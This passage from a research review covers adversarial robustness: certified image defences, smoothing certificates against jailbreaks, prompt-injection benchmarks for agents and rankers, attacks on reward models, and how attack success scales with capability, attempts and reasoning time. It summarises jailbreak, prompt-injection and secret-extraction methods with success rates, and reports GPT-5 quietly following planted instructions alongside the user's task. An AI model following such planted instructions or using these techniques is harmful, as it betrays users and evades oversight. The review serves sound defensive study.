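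| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute the decline to robust overfitting. The larger network may also have traded some wide margins for more correct answers, since an earlier network, AOL, had 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255 but only 71.6% natural accuracy. Training on synthetic images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points. With those images, doubling the network's size improved certified accuracy at every radius, though by only 0.9 points at the largest.

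### Why certificates and attack results are hard to compare

The 41.2% that LipNeXt certifies on ImageNet cannot be compared with the 71.0% that the largest AdvXL network keeps under AutoAttack, because LipNeXt is tested under an ℓ2 limit and AdvXL under an ℓ∞ limit. Changing every colour value in an ImageNet picture by the full 4/255 that the ℓ∞ limit allows produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 6.1. If an attack changes every value equally, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 covers changes of only up to 0.66/255, and one of radius 36/255 only up to 0.09/255. However, an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1 may change a single value from its minimum to its maximum, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

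Smoothing could in principle certify a radius of 6.1, which would cover every ℓ∞ attack at 4/255. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies would require a noise level σ of at least 1.6, even if the model gave every copy the same label. The highest noise level in the studies above is 1, and certified accuracy is already low at that level.

Certificates can also substantially understate a network's true robustness. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained small ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the Lipschitz constant and measured both their certified and empirical robustness.

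| Limit on Lipschitz constant | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Certified, ℓ2 radius 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

The network in the last row has almost no certified accuracy at 0.14, but it classifies a third of images correctly under AutoAttack, even when the attack's budget is more than three times as large. The loose bound probably causes most of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 87.0% natural accuracy and 61.9% accuracy under the same attack. The latter is about 20 points higher than for the Lipschitz network with similar natural accuracy, but the ResNet-18 has no certificate.

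Their method, LiST, adjusts the limit automatically after each pass through the data, tightening it if the network is too confident on held-out images and loosening it if the network is not confident enough. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 images, LiST loosened the limit from 15.7 to 34.7. Natural accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.9%, but certified accuracy fell from 37.6% to 25.8%. More data therefore does not necessarily raise certified accuracy, because the training method may use it to fit a steeper function. Chiron and colleagues can shift the balance back towards robustness by changing a setting in the loss, which gave 76.9% natural and 63.1% certified accuracy.

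### Certificates for language models

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, because a word cannot change by a small fraction. SmoothLLM, the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, instead changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. If k is 5 and each character in a 100-character attack string has a 10% chance of changing, the attack has a 97.6% chance of failing on any one copy.

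*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds, because the success of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. The paper instead makes the weaker assumption that a changed attack still works with probability at most ε. If ε is 20%, a copy in the example disables the attack at least 78% of the time.

Later methods change the type of noise or extend the theory. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes random parts of the prompt but keeps the fixed template around it, which the application depends on. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and proposes one that needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works with closed models.

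The SmoothLLM guarantees are weaker than those for images because the values of k and ε come from tests on known attacks. The guarantee would not cover a new attack that still works after more characters are changed.

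## Whether more capable models are harder to attack without special training

The evidence is mixed on whether language models get harder to attack as they improve in general. Howe and colleagues found that larger undefended models were more robust on only some tasks, and later comparisons are no more consistent. Most deployed models have no certified guarantee of robustness, and developers rarely publish how much they trained a model against attacks.

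A "better" model may be larger, more capable, or more heavily trained for safety, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Capability means how well a model does on ordinary tasks. It depends on data and training as well as the number of parameters, so a new small model can beat an old large one. Size, capability and safety training usually increase together, so someone comparing published models can mistake the effect of safety training for an effect of size.

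The older chat models Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B have the same number of parameters, and Panfilov and colleagues found that both scored 26% to 27% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. But the Llama 2 models are much harder to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this is because of Llama 2's safety training, which also makes the models refuse some harmless requests.

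### Agents that read untrusted text

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or a file. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that run commands on a computer. It set 40 tasks, such as fixing errors or deploying software, and planted 56 different malicious instructions in material the agents would come across. Another language model judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. The table shows 11 of the models.

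| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62.5% | 18.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.5% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% |

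The larger model was more robust in the Llama and Gemma families and less robust among the Qwen models, although Qwen3-4B is also a newer generation than the other two. Task performance did not predict robustness any better than size did. Three models each completed 92.5% of the tasks, but the attack success rate against them ranged from 12.6% to 41.9%.

The correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro score was −0.28, so capability accounts for about 8% of the variation between models. The plotted comparison covers 16 models and leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.25.

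Some of the rates also reflect the test conditions. The lowest, 3.2% for Claude-Sonnet-4.6, came from runs that a spending limit cut short. When Nguyen and colleagues looked for traces of an attack instead of relying on the judge, the rate for GPT-5.4 rose to 19.6%, much closer to GPT-5's 25.8%. They also replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, with the same models and tasks, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some drop is likely when repeating only successful attacks, but this one is large enough to suggest that the software around a model also affects whether attacks succeed.

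People who adapt their attacks to each model provide a harder test than a fixed benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large public competition to attack AI agents. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable overall, but this did not hold consistently for individual models, and newer models were not reliably safer. In a similar 2026 competition, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded against all 13 models.

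### Search rankers

Larger language models tend to be easier to attack when used as rankers, which read a search query and several documents and pick the most relevant document. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in documents to make rankers favour those documents.

In the next table, attack success is how often one type of planted text made the model choose the attacked document from a set of four. Ranking quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the top ten results of a full search. The attacked score is the average across four versions of the attack, each with planted text in every irrelevant document the model had to rank.

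| Model | Attack success rate | Ranking quality, no attack | Ranking quality, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36.8% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.6% | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.7% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.4% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.0% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.1% | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90.5% | 0.72 | 0.17 |
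| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 5.3% | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Gemma-3-1B barely responds to the planted text, but it also barely responds to the query, which makes it useless as a ranker. A simple keyword search scores 0.51, more than twice the model's score.

The larger Qwen3 models lose more ranking quality under attack, mostly because they start with higher scores, since all five end up between 0.19 and 0.30. In the Gemma family, the two larger models do end up worse, scoring below 0.2 under attack compared with 0.41 for Gemma-3-4B.

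The trend is less regular in other settings. When the models chose between two documents, the same type of planted text succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-0.6B, 3% against the 1.7B model and 98% against the 14B model. Another type worked better against the 0.6B model than against any larger Qwen3 model.

Flan-T5-XL is both useful as a ranker and hard to mislead. It is an encoder–decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. The other models in the table read only from left to right. Yin and colleagues think this design, or the way Flan-T5 was pretrained, explains its resistance. The comparison doesn't show which is responsible, but either would matter more here than size.

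### Twenty models from 1.5 billion to a trillion parameters

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, compared 20 models over a much wider range of sizes. Wang placed false facts, preferences, instructions or personas in a model's context and counted how often they affected its answers. The rate was 20% for the smallest model, 50% for the largest and 100% for two others.

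Wang fitted a line to the seven models tested under the same protocol. The published rates imply that vulnerability rises by about 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. But the 95% interval runs from roughly −20 to +60 points (p = 0.256), so the data are compatible with a large increase, no effect or a decrease. Only one of the seven models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, has more than 14 billion parameters, and its size is an estimate. A line through all 20 models rises by only about 6 points per tenfold increase.

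The scoring method may exaggerate the vulnerability of capable models. This comparison relied on keywords and similarity of meaning, and keyword matching can count a correction such as "not Lyon, but Paris" as a success for the attacker because it contains the word "Lyon". Wang found that on false-fact tests the keyword method had an 83% false-positive rate when checked against a language-model judge. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models with a 100% attack success rate in this comparison, had a rate of only 50% in a separate experiment that used a judge.

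Four of the seven models are easier to compare because they belong to one family, Qwen2.5-coder. Their rates were 20% at 1.5 billion parameters, 30% at 3 billion, 70% at 7 billion and 60% at 14 billion. Wang suggests that the smallest models may fail to follow the planted instructions, as they fail to follow many legitimate ones.

### Following instructions and recognising attacks

A planted instruction succeeds only if the model accepts it as legitimate and can carry it out. Better instruction-following makes the model more likely to be able to carry it out, while better understanding of where the text came from, or what it is meant to achieve, makes the model less likely to accept it. The invented figures below show how these two effects can combine.

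| Model | Accepts the instruction | Can carry it out | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Middling | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Strong | 30% | 98% | 29% |

Someone who studied only the first two models would conclude that capability makes attacks easier, while someone who studied only the last two would conclude the opposite. Real models may not follow this curve, because a model can get better at following instructions without getting better at judging whose instructions to follow. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as part of its task and carried them out along with the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

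Understanding helps most when the model can check the planted text against what it already knows. In Wang's tests with a judge, Llama-3.1-8B rejected false facts that contradicted its knowledge in all ten runs, though two Qwen2.5-coder models accepted them. Llama-3.1-8B still followed planted preferences and instructions ten turns later in every run, presumably because no fact it knew contradicted them.

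The type of attack matters for the same reason. A jailbreak is a request for something harmful, so understanding the request better can help a model refuse it. A prompt injection may look like a request for routine work, and the model has to detect that it did not come from the user.

Developers can also use good instruction-following for defence. When Nguyen and colleagues added a warning about planted instructions to the prompts of five models, the average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. They ran this test on tasks where attacks usually worked, so the drop would be smaller elsewhere. The drop is still far larger than any difference between model sizes in their main results.

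### Reward models

Researchers can use reward models to study how size affects robustness in a setting where following instructions matters little. Reward models give a numerical score to a chatbot's answer, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. An attacker edits a bad answer until it scores higher than a good one.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2. The same developer trained all three on 26 million comparisons between answers, with no known adversarial training. This removes most of the confounding with safety training, although the 8B model starts from a slightly different generation of Llama. The first three rows of the table show the success rates of different kinds of small edits, and the last row shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into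 a good answer raised its score.

| Change to the answer | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Natural-looking word swaps | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The 3B model was the hardest to fool with all three kinds of edit, and the 8B model was about as easy to fool as the 1B model. There was only one model of each size, so the 3B result may be partly due to chance in training. But robustness showed no sign of growing with size, even though the larger models are better at judging answers.

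Adversarial training made a bigger difference. Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3B reward model against simple edits. At the highest training strength, the edits' success rate dropped from 93.3% to 29.7%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not fall.

### The gap between attacker and target

The strongest evidence that capability protects a model comes from Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, which used language models to attack 29 targets. The researchers removed the attackers' safety training, because a model that refuses to help with an attack would look like a weak attacker. They gave every target the same safety instructions. For each pair of attacker and target, they tried up to four automated methods, allowing up to 25 attempts per method at each of 50 harmful requests, and used the most successful method in the analysis.

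An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Scores on subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than scores on scientific subjects, perhaps because persuading a model resembles persuading a person. Success fell against more capable targets, and the drop became steep once the target's score reached about 62%, the best attacker's score.

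To combine the two trends, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score into odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 80% gives odds of 4. They fitted a line for each target, and the median line can be written as:

odds of success = 0.45 × (attacker's odds ÷ target's odds)^1.73

To forecast how human attackers will fare, they assumed that a skilled person would score 89.8%, which gives odds of 8.8. A target that scores 95% has odds of 19. The ratio is 0.46, and raising it to the power of 1.73 gives 0.26. Multiplying by 0.45 gives odds of 0.12, or a success rate of 11%. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

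| Attacker's score | Target at 62% | Target at 80% | Target at 90% | Target at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (best attacker tested) | 31% | 9% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 89.8% (assumed human) | 89% | 64% | 30% | 11% |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 97% | 87% | 62% | 31% |

A given attacker succeeds less often as targets improve (along each row) and more often as it is replaced by better attackers against the same target (down each column). A deployed model can therefore become less safe without changing, when someone releases a more capable open model that attackers can use. If attackers and targets improve together, the attack success rate stays at 31%.

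A version of the curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for closed models from Google and OpenAI that were not used in the fit. But those models scored higher than every attacker, so the figures for stronger attackers against strong targets are extrapolations. Near the top of the scale, these figures also depend on small differences in test scores. If the target scored 98% instead of 95%, the forecast for the human attacker would fall from 11% to 2%.

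Safety training is the main confound. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their capability would predict, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so heavy safety training can give a weak model protection that a more capable one may lack. Developers do not publish how much compute they use for safety training, so nobody can yet separate its effect from that of capability across these models.

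The forecast also holds the attacker's methods and effort fixed. Better methods shift the curve in the attacker's favour, and people learn from each success. More attempts can also raise the success rate. When Tamber and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained search model, a small search succeeded 9% of the time and a larger search of the same kind succeeded 78% of the time.

### Superhuman Go programs

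Programs that play the board game Go provide a counterexample, from another field, to the capability-gap curve's implication that a much weaker attacker should rarely succeed. KataGo, released in 2019, plays far better than any human, and many professionals use it for practice and analysis. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo. They won without playing strong Go, by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

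General skill did not reliably predict success here because the attackers had trained against one particular opponent. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve could fail to account for similarly specialised attackers among language models, though they note that existing ones often work poorly against newer targets.

Defensive training did not solve the problem either. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly by exploiting variations of the same weakness. Go should favour the defender, since its rules are fixed and the programs are already superhuman at playing against an opponent.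 Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences generalise too inefficiently from the attacks used in training, and that those attacks are not varied enough.

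## Whether compute spent at answering time favours the defender

Adversarial training protects best against attacks like those used in training, as the Go experiments showed. Defences that use compute when the model answers could avoid this problem if they work without predicting the attack. Randomised smoothing already uses compute this way, but each type of noise protects against only certain kinds of change to the input. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested a more general approach by letting reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, think for longer.

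### Longer thinking

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, with no adversarial training for the tasks. They increased thinking time with the same setting that improves the models' ordinary performance. They also varied the attacker's budget and measured success rates for each combination of budget and thinking time. Depending on the attack, the budget was the length of the attacker's text, the number of planted instructions, the number of optimisation steps or the number of attempts (up to 25).

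Most of the tasks had one clearly correct answer. In the mathematical tasks, the models had to add or multiply two-digit numbers or solve harder problems from a standard benchmark. The attacker controlled a marked block of text in each prompt, which the model was supposed to ignore. Depending on the test, the attack succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In a browsing task, the attacker planted instructions in a web page to make the model output "COMPROMISED".

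On the mathematical tasks, attacks with larger budgets succeeded more often, but for any fixed budget the success rate tended towards zero as the model's thinking time grew. On the browsing task, the success rate reached zero in most settings. When the attacker wanted the model to answer with seven times the correct value, however, a little extra thinking at first raised the success rate, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instruction.

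Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without knowing which level they faced. They searched until they had 20 successful prompts per level. The researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four levels.

| Thinking level | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
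| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

If every attempt at a given level has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts per success, measured over 20 successes, has a standard error of about a fifth of its value. Levels 2 to 4 are therefore indistinguishable, but the doubling from level 1 to level 5 is probably real. Even at the highest level, a skilled person needed only about 23 attempts on average.

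Longer thinking did not help when the rules were ambiguous. Against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, the models became more robust as they thought for longer. But an automated attacker that could reword harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking time. Zaremba and colleagues found that many of the resulting answers did not clearly break OpenAI's rules, although the automated grader counted them as failures. They conclude that thinking helps a model apply a rule it already knows to an unfamiliar case but does not supply a missing rule. The model must also already be able to tell instructions from untrusted text.

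An attacker can also interfere with the model's thinking. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to mislead, though the attack worked less well on o1-preview. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning can be a bad sign too. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most thinking than in cases with a typical amount. In many of the long cases, the model seemed stuck in an unproductive loop.

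### When the attacker can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. A model that reached the limit had to answer at once, and one that stopped early received a prompt to continue. The tests covered planted instructions, attempts to extract a secret from the model's prompt, and harmful requests. The table gives approximate results for some of the models.

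| Test | What counts as a failure | Model | Robust at 100 tokens | Robust at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Final answer | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Secret extraction | Final answer | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests | Final answer | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Planted instructions | Reasoning | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | Below 20% |

In the first two tests, the prompts stated the rule that the model had to follow, which may explain why thinking helped. Extra thinking made little difference on harmful requests, which are more ambiguous. But it can help when the harm is hard to notice. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines several pieces of information. The share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high.

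The last row of the table shows the reversal. Wu and colleagues point out that a longer text has more places for a secret or a dangerous detail to appear. If every token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing one, 100 tokens would reveal something 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens 80% of the time. When they counted failures that appeared in the reasoning text, robustness to secret extraction and harmful requests also fell as the budget grew.

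Part of this result comes from how failures are counted, because one failure anywhere in the reasoning counts and later tokens cannot undo it. For planted instructions, the result may also matter little in practice. Zaremba and colleagues give an example in which a model discussed a planted instruction to answer 42, rejected it and multiplied correctly. But a leaked secret or a dangerous recipe does harm wherever it appears, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

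Hiding the reasoning protects against some of these failures, but not if the model can call outside tools while it reasons. In a simulation of that setup, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Hidden reasoning can also leak. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which people extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

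### Why robust models may gain more

The OpenAI models were also vulnerable to altered images. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note that extra thinking only reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 39% against a version of o1 that can read images. They suggest that a model must represent an attacked image reasonably well before it can reason about it. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) holds that extra compute at answering time helps more when parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, so adversarially trained models should gain the most.

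McDonald and colleagues tested this on three versions of LLaVA: the ordinary model, one with the lightly fine-tuned FARE image encoder, and one with adversarial training throughout, built on ΔCLIP. A white-box attacker altered images to make the model misstate an object's shape, colour or texture. As a defence, the researchers added a correct description of the object to the prompt, with an instruction to trust this text over the image. They repeated the description up to five times as a simple way to use more compute. The table shows how many PGD steps the attacker needed on average.

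| Model | Perturbation budget | No description | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| With FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Ordinary LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| With FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Adversarially trained throughout | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, the attack on the most robust model failed within the 100-step limit. As the hypothesis predicts, that model gained most at 64/255, and the FARE model gained more under the smaller budget, which is closer to the 2/255 used in its training. But most of the benefit came from the first copy of the description, which gives the model the correct answer as well as more text to process. For the most robust model, four more copies added 12 steps, and the standard errors of the averages were 8 to 10 steps. The experiment therefore supports the claim that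 robust models can use defensive instructions more strongly than the claim that extra compute helps them.

A second experiment used step-by-step reasoning. The models classified 200 images that had been altered to fool other models, along with the original versions.

| Model | Original, direct answer | Original, with reasoning | Altered, direct answer | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
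| Ordinary LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| With FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Adversarially trained throughout | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two adversarially trained models gained about ten points from reasoning on both original and altered images. The other three gained at most half as much on altered images as on originals. With 200 images, the difference between the 6.5-point gain for ordinary LLaVA and the 9.5-point gain for the FARE version could be due to chance, but the pattern across all five models supports the hypothesis. Model size does not explain the pattern, since the two largest models gained least on altered images.

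McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of reasoning tokens made it significantly more robust only after the team had adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder. So on images, compute at answering time seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

### Measuring the attacker's budget

Papers on language models often report an attack's success rate at a single budget, such as ten attempts, which can make two attacks look equally dangerous even when one needs far more compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the base version of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, which had not yet had any safety training. A white-box attack and a simple black-box attack both succeeded on every request within ten attempts. But reaching a 50% success rate took 59.3 trillion operations with the white-box attack and 9.2 trillion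 with the black-box one.

Their alternative is a risk–compute curve, which plots the share of requests an attack has broken against the average compute it has used per request. An attack stops at its first success, so it uses less compute on easy requests than on hard ones.

For example, suppose an attacker makes repeated attempts at four requests, and each attempt takes one unit of compute. The first request succeeds on attempt 1, the second on attempt 2 and the third on attempt 5, while the fourth never succeeds.

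| Attempts allowed | Requests broken | Average compute per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 75% | 3.25 |
| 10 | 75% | 4.50 |

Reaching 50% risk takes 1.75 units of compute. The curve also shows that the last five attempts produced no further successes, which you couldn't tell from a 75% success rate at ten attempts alone.

Which of two models is more robust can depend on the attacker's compute budget, so testing at a single budget can give the wrong ranking. Under one black-box attack, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the original Qwen3-4B was more robust than its safety-trained version at low budgets but less robust at high ones. After ten attempts, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version. An average over all requests can also hide which types of request are easiest to attack. For the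 safety-trained model, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between types of harmful request.

An attacker's budget can also be measured in calls to the target or in dollars. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares black-box attacks that make the same number of calls, because many evaluations keep each method's original search settings, which gives some methods larger budgets. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend before finding an attack that works on a set share of requests. Dollars are closer to what an attacker cares about, but dollar figures change with prices, whereas operation counts do not depend on the hardware.

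### Repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the chance that all N fail falls exponentially with N. Averaged over many requests, this chance of failure usually does not fall exponentially, because some requests are much harder to break than others.

The table compares two invented sets of requests. In the first, every request has a 10% chance of breaking on each attempt. The second is split into three equal groups, whose chances of 28%, 1.9% and 0.1% also average 10%.

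| Attempts | All requests at 10% | Group at 28% | Group at 1.9% | Group at 0.1% | Average of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 96% | 17% | 1% | 38% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 100% | 85% | 10% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Both sets look equally safe after one attempt. After 100, the attacker has broken almost every request in the first set but only 65% of the second. The easy requests break early, and further progress depends on the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves that the average follows a power law when the set contains enough requests with very small chances of success, distributed in a particular way. This condition also explains why the success rate rose faster than a power law in one test against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where every request eventually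 broke.

Papers from 2026 disagree on the exact shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a shift to exponential growth under some attacks. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a curve that levels off. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power-law exponent drifts and that the shift to exponential growth may come from using too few prompts.

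### Predicting risk from a small test

Testing every request a thousand times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a way to predict the result from fewer attempts. They make n attempts at each request and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the requests' chances of success. One of its parameters, α, then determines how quickly the share of unbroken requests shrinks:

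share unbroken after N attempts = share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

A small α means that many requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on any one attempt, so the unbroken share shrinks slowly. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should still be unbroken after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. It takes each request's observed success rate as exact, so it treats a request as unbreakable if all 100 attempts fail.

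In the hardest case, the true success rate was 88.6%, while the new method predicted 82.5% and the simpler one 67.0%. Nine of the new method's 12 predictions were too low, mostly by small amounts, so a developer relying on them would slightly underestimate the risk. The predictions apply only to the kind of requests, attack and judge they were based on. They also assume that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from failures may do better than predicted.

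These forecasts matter for comparing attacks as well as models. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate after fifteen.

### Thinking time against the number of attempts

An attacker can offset a lower chance of success per attempt by trying more often. If longer thinking halves a 1% chance, 200 attempts give about the same chance of at least one success (63%) as 100 did before. The human tests on o1-preview showed an effect of about this size between the lowest and highest thinking levels.

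Whether longer thinking favours the defender depends partly on who pays for it. Suppose doubling a model's thinking time halves an attack's chance of success. An attacker who pays for access to the model then needs twice as many attempts, each using about twice as much compute, so a successful attack costs about four times as much. An ordinary request costs only twice as much, so the defender gains by this measure. For adversarial training, by contrast, Howe and colleagues found that attack compute rose less than proportionally with the compute used for training. But longer thinking, unlike training, adds to the cost of every request, including harmless ones. Developers can limit that cost by using longer thinking only for high-stakes tasks.

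When an attacker plants instructions in a web page, the model's user, not the attacker, pays for the model's reasoning. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra from low to high reduced the success rate of such attacks from 19.4% to 17.6% with one attempt and from 48.4% to 43.6% with ten. Allowing ten attempts instead of one had a much larger effect, raising the success rate by 29 points at low effort and 26 points at high effort.

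## How far the gap with natural accuracy has narrowed

The success rate of an attack on a language model depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, which makes results from different years hard to compare. Image classifiers are easier to track, because researchers have kept the same perturbation limits for years and tested most of the leading models with AutoAttack. But how far the gap has narrowed still depends on whether one measures it in percentage points, as a ratio of errors, or as the distance to the best non-robust model.

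### The CIFAR-10 record

The table shows successive record holders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The figures for 2019 to 2024 come from the RobustBench leaderboard of Croce and colleagues. The 2017 figure is the one Mądry and colleagues reported against 20 steps of PGD, so it would probably be a little lower under AutoAttack. The last column compares each model with an ordinary classifier that reaches 99.5%, the highest natural accuracy Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10.

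| Year | Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points | Error ratio | Distance to best non-robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wide ResNet | 87.3% | 45.8% | 41.5 | 4.3 | 53.7 |
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.2 | 3.9 | 40.0 |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2 | 3.8 | 33.6 |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 25.7 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
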